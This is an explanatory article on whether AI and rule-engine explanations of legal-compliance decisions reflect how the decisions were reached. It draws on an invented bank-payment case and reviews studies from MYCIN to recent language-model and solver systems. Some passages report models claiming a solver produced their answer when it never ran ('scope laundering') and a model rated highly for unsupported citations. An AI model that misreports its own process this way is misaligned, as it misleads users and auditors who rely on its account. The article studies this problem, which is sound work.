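# Do AI Explanations of Legal-Compliance Decisions Reflect How the Decision Was Reached?

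## Systems that answer compliance questions, and what a faithful explanation would be

Compliance question answering is the use of software to work out what a set of rules requires in a given situation. Regulated companies face compliance questions daily, such as whether a payment may go out, what an insurer must do when its capital runs low, or whom to inform about a suspicious transaction. Traditionally, a compliance officer answers them by reading the rulebook. Some AI systems now answer them and explain their answers in ordinary language. Even when an answer is correct, the reasons given in the explanation may have played no part in producing it.

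The rulebooks are long. *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the regulations of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, which run to 40 documents and about 640,000 words. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 27,869 practice questions from them. A typical question is what steps a firm must take when it suspects a transaction of involving money laundering. The relevant obligations may be spread across several documents, and a good answer has to include all of them and contradict none.

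A compliance decision has five parts: the question, the facts of the case, the written rules, the verdict (the system's answer, such as permitted or not permitted) and the explanation.

### The payment case

Take an invented example. A customer asks a bank to send $14,000, and the bank has three rules:

- R1 permits a payment if the bank has verified the customer's identity.
- R2 prohibits a payment above $10,000 unless a compliance officer has approved it.
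- R3 prohibits a payment to a listed party, such as a person under sanctions.

Prohibitions override permissions. The bank has verified the customer, no officer has approved the payment, and the payee is on the list. So R1 permits the payment, but R2 and R3 prohibit it. The verdict is "not permitted", and either prohibition alone would have been enough to produce it.

The override clause has real counterparts in software that controls access to computer systems, which must also decide what to do when one rule permits and another forbids. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list four standard procedures for this in XACML, a language for writing access policies. One is first-applicable, under which the first rule that fits the facts decides. Another is deny-overrides, under which a single prohibition outweighs any permission, so a program can stop as soon as it finds a prohibition.

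### Three designs

The oldest design is the rule engine, a program that applies encoded rules to stated facts to reach a verdict. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes one for police forces that need to know whether EU law lets them share or process personal data. An official describes the situation in a form, and the system stores the entries as a network of facts and applies the rules to it. Some rules test whether a legal article applies, others test whether the situation complies with it, and a third group records which rules take precedence over others. The system then reports whether the action is permitted, obligatory, prohibited or optional, and shows the legal sources of the rules that led to that result.

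Sometimes the engine reaches no decision. If no rule fires, the system asks the user for more facts. If rules fire and conflict, it records the conflict for an expert to fix. The cause is most likely a badly encoded rule or a missing exception. The payment case would produce such a conflict if somebody forgot to encode the override clause, since R1 and R3 give opposite conclusions.

A rule engine can also record which rules it applied, to which facts, and in what order. A program can then turn this record, called a trace, into sentences for the customer.

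The second design uses only a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses billions of stored numbers to compute how probable each possible next token is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In the payment case, the input would contain the question, the three rules and the facts, and the output would contain the verdict and some reasons. The program never calls up R3 and applies it as a separate step, so any influence R3 has occurs somewhere within these calculations.

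Users can ask such a model for the verdict straight away or ask it to write out reasoning steps first, known as a chain of thought. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) uses both kinds of prompt. One asks for only Yes, No, Unclear or Not applicable, and the other asks for intermediate explanations before the final answer, with the relevant line numbers of the document. A chain of thought can affect the verdict because it becomes part of the text from which the model computes the verdict, while an explanation written afterwards cannot.

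*A novel multi-step prompt approach for LLM-based Q&As* (Licari, Benedetto and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of Italy study, applies this design to real financial regulation. It uses questions about the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation that banks had sent to the European Banking Authority (EBA), along with the authority's official answers. The questions are hard, since industry experts had failed to settle them on their own. The system first collects the articles that the question names. OpenAI's GPT-4o (November 2024 version) then infers which other articles the question involves, and a ranking model trained on past questions picks five more from the regulation's roughly 500. All of this goes into a prompt with five sample answers and an instruction to reason step by step, and GPT-4o writes the reply.

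GPT-4o answered 26 of 46 questions about liquidity risk correctly (56.5%) when given five retrieved articles of law, and 21 (45.7%) when given only the question. A difference of five questions is a thin margin on such a small test. With ten or twenty retrieved articles, the number of correct answers fell to 23. Licari and colleagues treat the output as a draft for experts to refine.

Their scoring compares the model's reply with the EBA's official answer, without assessing how the model reached that reply. A reply counts as correct if its content agrees with the official answer, and as complete if it includes all the relevant regulatory references in that answer. GPT-4o scores the replies. In an earlier trial on 52 synthetic examples, its scores closely tracked a human expert's.

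Newer models get far more answers right. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested several systems on 110 questions about the EU AI Act. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, supplied with five retrieved excerpts per question, met every correctness criterion on about 89% of them. The earlier evaluation covered a different law with different questions, so the difference between the two results does not measure progress on one test. In the AI Act test, gpt-5.5 found 98.5% of the expected articles and annexes but only 90.5% of the expected sub-article references. Like the earlier evaluation, this one did not score the systems' reasoning, although its answer format included an optional field for it.

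In the third design, a language model works with a rule engine or a solver. Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, built such a system for Taiwanese financial law. The language model translates statutes and case facts into logical and arithmetic conditions, a step called formalization. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether such conditions can all be true at once, does the legal arithmetic.

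One case concerned an insurer with capital at 111% of the amount required for its risks. The statute requires corrective measures from any insurer between 50% and 150%, and this one had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. The system added the assumption that no penalty was due and used the solver to check whether all the statements could be true together. They could not, and the solver returned the conflicting conditions, which were the capital level, the penalty rule and the missing measures. Another component then turns such results into a report for human readers, a step called narration.

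The model's first translation was correct in 86.2% of 87 cases. The regulator had already imposed a penalty in all 87, and when the solver found no violation, the system rewrote the conditions until the solver found one. A bank assessing a new payment has no known outcome to guide such corrections.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Now suppose the bank uses a rule engine that checks R3 first and stops at the first prohibition. Its trace has one entry: R3, payee listed, prohibited. The engine never evaluated the amount. The bank might send the customer any of these four explanations.

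| Explanation | Faithful | Legally valid | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payee is a listed party. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The payment is above $10,000 and no officer approved it. | No | Yes | No |
| The payee is a listed party, and the payment is above $10,000 without approval. | In part | Yes | Yes |
| The bank has not verified the customer's identity. | No | No | No |

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the verdict. It is legally valid if the grounds it states justify the verdict under the governing law, and complete if it states every ground that a reference standard requires. In the table, the standard is that the customer should learn of every prohibition that applied.

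The second explanation is true, and a court that looked only at R2 would uphold the refusal, but the amount played no part in the engine's decision. A customer who believes the letter may get an officer's approval, resubmit the payment and be refused again. The third explanation would help that customer most, although half of it describes a check that the engine never ran. If the engine had evaluated all three rules before deciding, the whole of the third explanation would have been faithful.

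Whether an explanation is complete depends on the standard. The Bank of Italy team used the list of references in the EBA's own answer as its standard. If the law required the bank to name only one sufficient ground, the first explanation would count as complete.

An explanation can also be faithful without being legally valid. Suppose a programmer mistyped R2's threshold as $1,000, and the engine refuses a $4,000 payment to a payee who is on no list. A letter saying "The payment is above $1,000 and no officer approved it" would describe exactly how the engine reached its decision, but would give a bad reason in law. The letter would still help an auditor, because it exposes an error that a letter citing the real rulebook would hide.

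### Faithful and plausible

The fourth explanation in the table is false, but a customer who has just changed address might well believe it. That makes it plausible, which is different from being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of the difference. It defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". To illustrate the danger, it describes a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge relies on it in a decision with legal consequences.

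A reader cannot tell the two properties apart by reading the text. If a second bank used an engine identical to the first except that it checked R2 before R3, both banks would send the same letter about the $10,000 limit, word for word, but only the second bank's letter would be faithful. A reader with the case file could establish that the letter is true and legally valid by confirming that the payment was too large and that nobody had approved it. The reader still could not tell whether the letter is faithful, because neither the letter nor the file records the order of the checks.

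Trial payments could not distinguish the two engines either, because both give the same verdict on every possible payment. Only their traces or their code would show how they differ in reasoning. The engines are therefore a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg presented this as a working assumption of the field and left debate about its merits for later.

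Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not rate explanations for faithfulness at all. Someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and everyone else is rating how convincing it sounds. They also reject comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people, because those answers reflect what the model should have done. They also do not accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with its help because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works.

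Language models make the problem more pressing because they produce convincing text so easily. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two mid-sized open models answer 2,138 questions that European banking and securities regulators had already answered officially. Three other models graded the answers from 1 to 5. On the banking questions, the better of the two averaged 4.57 for staying on topic and 2.40 for accuracy. The researchers then trained a smaller model in several ways. The version that the graders rated highest cited about five sources per answer, roughly three times as many as the others, and most of those citations had no support in the official answers.

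Deußer, Pillai and colleagues found the same thing with the Abu Dhabi rulebooks in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Without the rule text, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still scored 0.657 out of 1 on a common measure of answer quality, compared with 0.668 with the text. The answers it gave without the text read like regulation, but they misstated obligations and cited nothing.

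Both results come from models well below the current frontier, and both concern agreement with the law rather than faithfulness. Still, they show that a reader or an automatic grader can infer little from a well-written paragraph with references.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model has no access to the process behind its own answer. When asked why it refused the payment, the model predicts more tokens, just as it did when refusing, and has no record of how it reached that decision. The request for reasons can even change the verdict, so the model may explain a decision it would not otherwise have made. The paper is an opinion piece and leaves open how often self-explanations are unfaithful. It also cites experiments in which people found such explanations persuasive when the answer was wrong.

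Jacovi and Goldberg would not exempt a rule engine from testing, even though it looks safe by comparison, because they regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their cautionary example is attention, a component of language models that shows how strongly the model weights each word. Researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until experiments cast doubt on this use.

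They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input on which the omission shows. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. "The payee is a listed party" omits how the bank matched the name to the list, which most customers could accept. The joined design needs more care because its process has several stages. A letter might report exactly which conditions the solver found in conflict but omit that a language model had earlier recorded "the officer has seen the request" as "not approved".

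## Explanations read from a rule engine's own record

In the payment case, a rule engine starts with the facts about the customer, the amount, the missing approval and the payee. The engine takes a rule and looks for facts that satisfy its conditions. If it finds them, the rule fires, which means that the engine adds the rule's conclusion to its store of facts, where other rules can use it. An engine that evaluates all three rules would record this trace:

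1. R1 fired because the bank has verified the customer. Conclusion: permitted.
2. R2 fired because the amount is above $10,000 and no officer has approved it. Conclusion: prohibited.
3. R3 fired because the payee is on the list. Conclusion: prohibited.
4. The override clause cancelled the conclusion of R1. Verdict: not permitted.

A second program builds the explanation by working backward through the trace from the verdict. It finds the lines the verdict depends on and replaces each with a prepared sentence. Here, the letter would include the sentences for lines 2 and 3 but leave out line 1, because line 4 cancelled it.

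If the engine writes each line of the trace as it applies the rule, the trace guarantees that the cited rules fired on the cited facts. A language model's account of its own answer has no such guarantee. The guarantee does not cover rules that the engine never evaluated. The trace also omits the purpose of each rule and does not show whether the programmer encoded the law correctly, and a customer may not be able to follow it.

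Many engines stop checking as soon as they reach a verdict, so the trace depends on the order of the checks. The table compares three engines before and after an officer approves the $14,000 payment. All three reject the payment both times.

| Order of checks | Trace before approval | Trace after approval |
|---|---|---|
| R3, then R2, stopping at the first prohibition | R3 fired | R3 fired |
| R2, then R3, stopping at the first prohibition | R2 fired | R2 did not fire, R3 fired |
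| All three rules | R1, R2 and R3 fired | R1 and R3 fired |

With the engine in the second row, the bank's stated reason changes from the amount to the payee, although the payee was on the list all along, so the customer might suspect the bank of making up a new reason. The three engines apply the same law because prohibitions override permissions whatever the order of the rules, and a programmer may have chosen that order only for speed. Under the first-applicable procedure, however, the order is part of the policy, and moving R1 to the front would let the payment through.

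### Reasoning backwards from the question

In goal-directed reasoning, a rule engine starts from the question and looks for rules that could answer it, instead of applying every rule to the facts. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates a large part of the 1981 act that defines British citizenship into Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C". To show A, Prolog tries to show B and then C, treating each as a new question.

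In a published dialogue, the user asks whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks for facts as it needs them. When it asks who Peter's father is, the user can type "why" to see the chain of rules connecting this question to Peter's citizenship. Once the program has confirmed that Peter was a citizen, the user can type "how" to see the rule it used and a numbered list of the conditions it established. Typing "how 2" displays the same information for the second condition.

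A user who opened every condition would end up with what logic programmers call a justification tree. The conclusion is at the root, and below it are the conditions of the rule that established it. Each condition leads to another rule or to a fact from the user, a database or a calculation, so the tree records which fact satisfied which condition. Sergot and colleagues also had to include the relevant section of the act in the conclusion, because one provision covers only people who are not already citizens under the two before it.

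A justification tree shows one successful route to the conclusion, and there may be others. Prolog tries rules in the order the programmer wrote them. Peter qualifies through his father, William, and the published dialogue contains no question about his mother, who might also have qualified. Sergot and colleagues note that the order of rules and conditions affects the quality of the dialogue, and that they put little effort into adjusting that order. They never intended the program for practical use and tested it on only a limited number of real and hypothetical people.

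Negative conditions need particular care. In Peter's case, the program accepts that he has not ceased to be a citizen when every attempt to show the opposite fails, a method called negation as failure. In the payment case, such an engine would conclude that no officer approved the payment if it found no record of approval. If the approval is in an email that nobody entered into the system, a letter saying "no officer approved the payment" would be false, even though it describes a step the engine took. The letter could accurately say "we have no record of an approval".

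The "why" and "how" commands go back to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN lists what it has already established about the organism, such as its shape, and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one level up the chain of reasoning, to show why the family is needed. HOW moves down the chain, to show where a fact came from. MYCIN cites Rule 27 for the conclusion that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, but for the result of a laboratory stain it prints "You said so" and the number of the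 question.

For every rule it tried, MYCIN also recorded whether the rule had succeeded and, if not, why. A doctor could therefore ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus and learn why the rules that would have pointed to it had failed. A bank would need such a record to explain any refusal that results from a missing permission. Suppose a customer whose identity the bank has not verified tries to send $4,000 to a payee who is not on any list. None of the three rules fires, so a trace that contained only successful rules would be empty. The only explanation for the refusal is the failed condition of R1.

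### A list of rules is not a derivation

The police data-sharing system designed by Bouche-Pillon and colleagues returns less information than a justification tree. It turns each legal rule into two queries in SPARQL, a language for searching networks of facts. One query tests whether the rule applies, and the other tests whether it has been followed.

Their main example is Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers sensitive data, such as data about a person's health or religion. The rule applies if the action involves processing such data. Its conditions are that the processing is strictly necessary, that there are safeguards for the person's rights, and that at least one of three grounds holds: the law authorizes the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person has made the data public. Since the article allows processing only under these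 conditions, the researchers add an unwritten default rule that prohibits such processing. When the conditions hold, both the default rule and Article 10 fire, and an exception rule then removes the default.

Every rule has one of four deontic types, meaning types of statement about what someone must or may do. A permission gives a right to act, and a "facultative" rule gives a right not to act. The other two types are obligations and prohibitions. Once the exception rules have run, the system combines the types of the rules that are left:

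| Types among the remaining rules | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission only | Permission |
| Facultative only | Facultative |
| Permission and facultative | Both, so the agency may choose |
| Obligation, alone or with permission | Obligation |
| Prohibition, alone or with facultative | Prohibition |
| Any other combination | Contradiction |

The explanation algorithm starts from two lists, one of the rules that apply and one of the rules whose conditions the situation meets. If no rule applies, it reports that the situation is outside the scope of the regulations. If some rules apply but the second list is empty, it requests more facts. If the result is a contradiction, it shows the user the conflicting rules and prompts the user to choose which should prevail. The user's answer becomes a temporary rule until an expert validates it, so a later explanation could rest partly on an earlier user's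 choice. In all other cases, the algorithm returns the result with the second list.

That list is not a derivation. For a lawful use of health data, the output would be "Permission" with Article 10 as its source. The official would not learn which of the three grounds held, although an agency that relies on a vital interest may have to defend its decision quite differently from one that relies on public data. The official also would not learn that a default prohibition had fired and that an exception rule had removed it. The list can even include rules that made no difference. When an obligation and a permission both remain, the algorithm returns both, although the result would be "Obligation" without the permission.

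The list is still faithful in what it includes, since every rule on it fired. The system evaluates all its rules before it decides, so it would return both R2 and R3 in the payment case. A programmer could bring the record closer to a derivation by also storing the facts that matched each query and the rules that the exceptions removed.

The system gives more detail when it cannot decide. For each rule that applies, it builds a decision tree in which every node tests one condition. The simpler of two methods follows each tree to the first condition that fails and prompts the user about it. It ranks the rules by how far down the tree that failure occurs, assuming that a late failure means the rule was nearly satisfied.

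Bouche-Pillon and colleagues point out two flaws in this method. In the Article 10 example, the system might ask whether the processing is necessary, run again with the answer, and only then detect that none of the three grounds holds either. The ranking can also mislead. A situation that fails only one early condition of a rule needs just one more fact, but it ranks below a situation that fails the last three conditions of another rule.

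Each time a condition fails, the improved method records it, deletes it from the rule and tries the rule again, until the remaining conditions are all met. The user then gets all the unmet conditions at once. Some conditions make no sense without others, so the method has to track these dependencies. For instance, if it deletes the condition that the user belongs to a police agency, it must also delete the condition that this agency has jurisdiction over the place.

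The researchers have tested the system only as a proof of concept. They extracted the rules by hand, and they say they still need to try a larger set of rules and run large-scale experiments on real data. They report no trial with police officers, so it is unknown whether officers understand the explanations or whether the better questions settle more cases.

### Comparisons and questions

People often want to know why they got a different result from somebody else. Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, built a tool that can explain such differences as well as print a trace. In their loan example, Alex earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,000 of it towards debts. One rule divides the debt payments by the income to get a ratio of 0.40, and another refuses anyone whose ratio is about 0.35 or more. The trace-based explanation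 contains both rules and the facts they used, while a shorter "contextual" version keeps only the last step.

The contrastive explanation compares Alex with Charlie, who got the loan. It lists every difference between them, including their credit scores of 680 and 700, but no rule in Alex's trace used a credit score. If Alex raised the score to 700 and changed nothing else, the debt ratio would still lead to a refusal. The tool's advice on how to obtain a loan is also based on a comparison with Charlie, and it mentions the credit score too.

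A contrastive explanation can therefore accurately describe how two cases differ without reflecting how the engine decided either one. One remedy would be to keep only the differences that also appear in the refused applicant's trace, which here would leave the monthly debt and the ratio. But if an engine stops at the first ground for refusal, this filter could remove a difference that matters. Seneviratne and colleagues designed the tool mainly for engineers debugging rules and left user studies to future work.

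*Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) describes a method at the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration that starts from the user's question. The method copies the rules, the variables and the links between them into a graph database, then fills in the values from a particular case. The paper distinguishes ten types of question. Five concern a single decision: what the system decided, why, why not something else, what would happen if an input changed, and how to get a desired result. The other five concern the system as a whole, such as which inputs it can use.

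They tried the method on a program that calculates interest on tax. When a taxpayer asks why they owe interest, a support worker can put the question to the system. It returns the late-payment rule with a link to the law, the conditions that the case met, and a diagram of how they connect. The people who write the rules can use the same graph to look for mistakes, such as unused inputs or variables that are never given a value.

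The method can answer "what" and "why" questions but not "what if" or "why not", because the graph database stores the links between rules and cannot recalculate a decision. Zuurmond and colleagues suggest connecting it to the live decision system. In the payment case, this would let a bank employee ask what would happen if an officer approved the payment. The engine would run again with that fact changed and show that R3 still prohibits the payment. MYCIN could answer some "why not" questions without running again, but only because it had saved a record of its failures.

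### What the rules leave out

Even a complete trace may not explain much. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. The program did not need that information to apply the rule.

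The reason for a rule matters when somebody is deciding whether to make an exception. A doctor who knows that tetracycline stains children's teeth might still prescribe it if the infection could kill the child. The payment trace omits the reason for R2 and contains only the threshold and the missing approval. R2 may exist to catch fraud or to limit losses from typing errors, and an officer considering approval would check different things in each case.

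Traces can also make arbitrary choices look like reasoning. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, it did so only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. The conditions inside a rule also served different purposes. The alcoholism rule required the patient to be over 17 only because the people who wrote it assumed that younger patients were not alcoholics and wanted to avoid a pointless question, but in a printed trace this condition looks like a medical reason. Clancey concluded that a program needs a separate record of the strategy behind the order of its steps, how its concepts are related, and the justification for each rule.

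Swartout ran into similar problems with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program explained itself by translating its own code into English. Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that this keeps the explanation consistent with the code, whereas explanations written in advance can become wrong when a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the text. But the translation included everything the code did. One explanation of how the program had adjusted for a thyroid condition had four substeps. Three were record-keeping, and the fourth said that the program had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, without saying plainly that it was lowering the dose.

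Swartout's solution was a system, XPLAIN, that writes the advice program and records why it wrote each part. XPLAIN starts with medical facts, such as that low potassium and high digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely, and general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that makes it more dangerous. It combines these into an instruction to reduce the dose when potassium is low, and saves the facts and the principle behind the instruction. When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, the system can give the medical reason.

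This justification is faithful to how XPLAIN wrote the program. It does not describe how the program computes a dose, because the program follows the finished instruction without consulting the medical facts again. A bank could likewise record the purpose of R2 when it writes the rule and quote that purpose in letters. The quotation would accurately explain why the rule exists, but the engine would not have used the purpose to decide on a particular payment.

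In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey looked back on his earlier work and gave up the idea that a rule's recorded purpose objectively documents why the rule is correct. The record is an account, written afterwards, of why somebody wrote the rule. It helps later readers interpret and improve the rule but doesn't prove it right.

### Constructing the explanation separately

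Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, went further than Swartout. They argued that explanations that are little more than a trace are far more suited to the engineers who maintain a system than to its users. They proposed that a separate process work out the explanation after the system has reached its conclusion. That process can rearrange the line of reasoning and add information the system never used.

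In the payment case, a separate program could use the verdict, the rulebook and the customer's file to write a letter that gives both prohibitions, even if the engine had stopped at R3. It could also state the purpose of the rules and leave out the record-keeping. Because the reason about the amount would come from this program rather than the trace, the bank would need to store the source of each sentence. An auditor could then check the sentence about the payee against the trace and the sentence about the amount against the rulebook and the customer's file.

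## Translating law into rules and results into sentences

Before a rule engine can run, somebody has to translate the law into rules and the case into facts. Afterwards, somebody has to translate the result into sentences. A mistake in either translation can mislead the customer even if the engine works perfectly.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, split the process into formalization, decision and narration. In the systems they study, a language model handles formalization and narration, and a solver makes the decision. The solver returns "satisfiable" if all parts of a logical formula can be true together, and "unsatisfiable" if they cannot.

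The meaning of the solver's verdict depends on which statement the program adds to the rules and facts. In the payment case, the program could add "the payment is permitted". If the solver then returns "unsatisfiable", that statement must be false, and the bank cannot make the payment. If the program had instead added "the payment is not permitted", "unsatisfiable" would mean that the bank can make it. Huang and Deng write ρ(v) for the answer that a verdict v implies.

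They define faithfulness separately for each stage. Here D(φ) is the solver's correct verdict on the formula φ, and φ′ is the formula the user intended.

| Stage | Output | Condition for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Formalization | The formula φ | It gets the same verdict as the intended formula: D(φ) = D(φ′) |
| Decision | The verdict v | It is the correct verdict on the formula: v = D(φ) |
| Narration | The written answer | Its conclusion is the one that the verdict implies, ρ(v) |

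If all three conditions hold, the conclusion equals ρ(D(φ′)), the correct answer to the question. But a system could meet all three and still give the customer a false reason, because the conditions cover only verdicts and conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness also covers the reasoning.

### A wrong fact behind a right verdict

Suppose the bank's file on the $14,000 payment contains the note "The officer has seen the request". A language model turns the file into facts for an engine that evaluates all three rules. No officer has approved the payment, but the model records the note as an approval.

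| | Correct facts | Facts as encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's approval | No | Yes |
| Rules that fire | R1, R2 and R3 | R1 and R3 |
| Verdict | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Verdict if the payee were not on the list | Not permitted | Permitted |

The verdict is the same either way, so this counts as a faithful formalization under Huang and Deng's definition. The bank's letter would give the payee as the only reason. That reason would be legally valid and would accurately describe what the engine did, but the customer would not learn about the missing approval. If the customer then sent the $14,000 to someone not on the list, the bank would make a payment that R2 prohibits.

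An auditor who compared the letter with the trace would find no discrepancy, because the error occurred before the trace began. To find the error, the auditor would need to compare the officer's note with the fact the model derived from it.

### Encoding a rule means interpreting it

Rules need the same kind of translation as facts, and a mistake in a rule affects every case. A programmer has to decide in advance what a rule means, whereas a compliance officer can wait until a difficult case comes up. The programmer must decide, for example, whether R3 covers a company that a listed person owns, and whether R2 covers two payments of $7,000 on the same day. If the programmer decides that R3 covers such companies, the trace will show only that R3 fired, and the customer will not learn that the refusal depended on the programmer's reading of "listed party".

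The text that the programmer encodes may also omit exceptions. For example, sanctions authorities can license particular payments to people on their lists, and the licensing rules may be in a separate document. If nobody encodes those rules, the engine will refuse a licensed payment and correctly report that the payee is on the list.

Sometimes the law itself is defective. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) describes a US statute that applies tax-reporting and withholding provisions to gambling by Native American tribes but cites a chapter of the tax code about taxes on wagers. A programmer would have to follow either the description or the citation. The paper also mentions a Utah provision that the state's supreme court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other, so no encoding could have been faithful to all of its text.

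Chaudhri and colleagues therefore treat the written regulation as the authority and the encoded version as a supporting tool. They recommend executable rules mainly for requirements that are precise and measurable. R2's threshold fits that description better than its exception, because the program can read the amount from the payment but may need a person to decide what counts as approval.

### What lawyers infer and what strictly follows

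Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how often a reasonable reading of a contract relies on something the contract does not state. They started from ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from an agreement with a statement, and a label records whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The original labels reflect ordinary interpretation. Wang and colleagues relabeled a subset using strict logic:

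- Entailment: the passage cannot be true while the statement is false.
- Contradiction: the passage and the statement cannot both be true.
- Neutral: neither of these holds.

One passage allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Under the strict definition, the label is neutral for the claim that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Although the claim seems to follow, the passage does not guarantee that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

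The relabeling changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. Wang and colleagues report relabeling 400 examples, but their label counts add up to 500, so the share that changed was either about 27% or about 22%. The strict standard also required judgment. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples and disagreed mostly about whether a passage entailed a statement or left it open. A logician settled the disagreements.

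The researchers then added slightly altered statements that needed no missing assumption, bringing the total to 610 examples. They tested five language models on these examples in three main ways. In the simplest, the model read the guidelines and chose a label. In the second, the model translated the passage and the statement into logic, and the researchers prompted it to get a label by running a solver, but the model wrote the answer itself. In the third, the researchers ran the model's translation through an actual solver, Z3.

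| Model | Direct answer | Model's own answer from the logic | Z3's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Giving every example the most common label would have scored 48%. Three of the five models did best when they answered from the logic themselves, and none did best with the solver. The solver did worse partly because some of the code was broken. Even after three rounds of repairs, DeepSeek's translation gave no usable program in 23.6% of cases, and Llama's in 28.7%.

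When the models answered from the logic themselves, they often presented their label as the solver's result even though they had not run the code, and Z3 gave a different label when the researchers ran it. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its frequency ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the invalid programs. If a bank received the sentence "The solver found a contradiction" in such a case, it would have a false account of the process, even if the label was right. The bank can prevent this by having its own software run the solver and store the output.

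Running the solver does not help if the model has added something to the law. One passage required each party to return materials on request, but the model's translation added permissions, as well as duties that continue after the contract ends. A solver can derive a conclusion from an invented duty as rigorously as from a real one, and its trace would list both in the same format.

Strict logic is not the legal standard either. Wang and colleagues point out that lawyers normally read a contractual duty as excluding illegal conduct, even if the contract does not say so. A system therefore needs assumptions to answer many ordinary questions, but adding them without telling the user would hide what decided the case. They suggest that a solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result, which a lawyer could then accept or reject. The bank's officer might see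 "This payment is prohibited if a company owned by a listed person counts as a listed party". The researchers have not yet tested this idea. Stronger models than these five now exist and may translate contracts more reliably.

### Turning financial rules into programs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Compliance-to-Code*, tested language models on writing compliance programs. Experts extracted 1,159 units from 361 Chinese financial regulations. Each unit records whom a rule covers, when it applies, what it requires and any relevant context. The experts also recorded how units depend on each other, for instance when one cancels another. The team used these units to make 307 programming tasks, with tests to check the results.

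One rule covers companies that give shareholders a large number of free shares, which the regulation defines elsewhere as at least five new shares for every ten held. A company may not announce such a plan if its earnings per share would be below 0.2 yuan afterward. Suppose a company earns 0.28 yuan per share and plans to issue five new shares for every ten. The profit from every 10 shares would be spread over 15, so earnings per share would fall to 0.28 × 10/15, or about 0.19 yuan, and the plan would break the rule.

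One model's program compared the limit with the earnings before the new shares. It would have passed this company, and a report based on its trace would have stated that earnings were 0.28 yuan against a limit of 0.2. Both numbers are real, so a reader might not notice that the rule requires a different earnings figure. In the program as printed in the paper, a comment above the faulty line describes the correct calculation.

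In most of the tasks, the model had to fill in up to three missing lines, but in 58 it had to write a whole program. On those 58, Qwen3-8B, a small model, succeeded on fewer than 1% of first attempts when given only the regulation. With the experts' breakdown of the rule and one worked example, it succeeded on about 35%. Adding written reasoning steps raised this to about 60%. Without the worked example, it solved none on the first attempt, even with the experts' breakdown.

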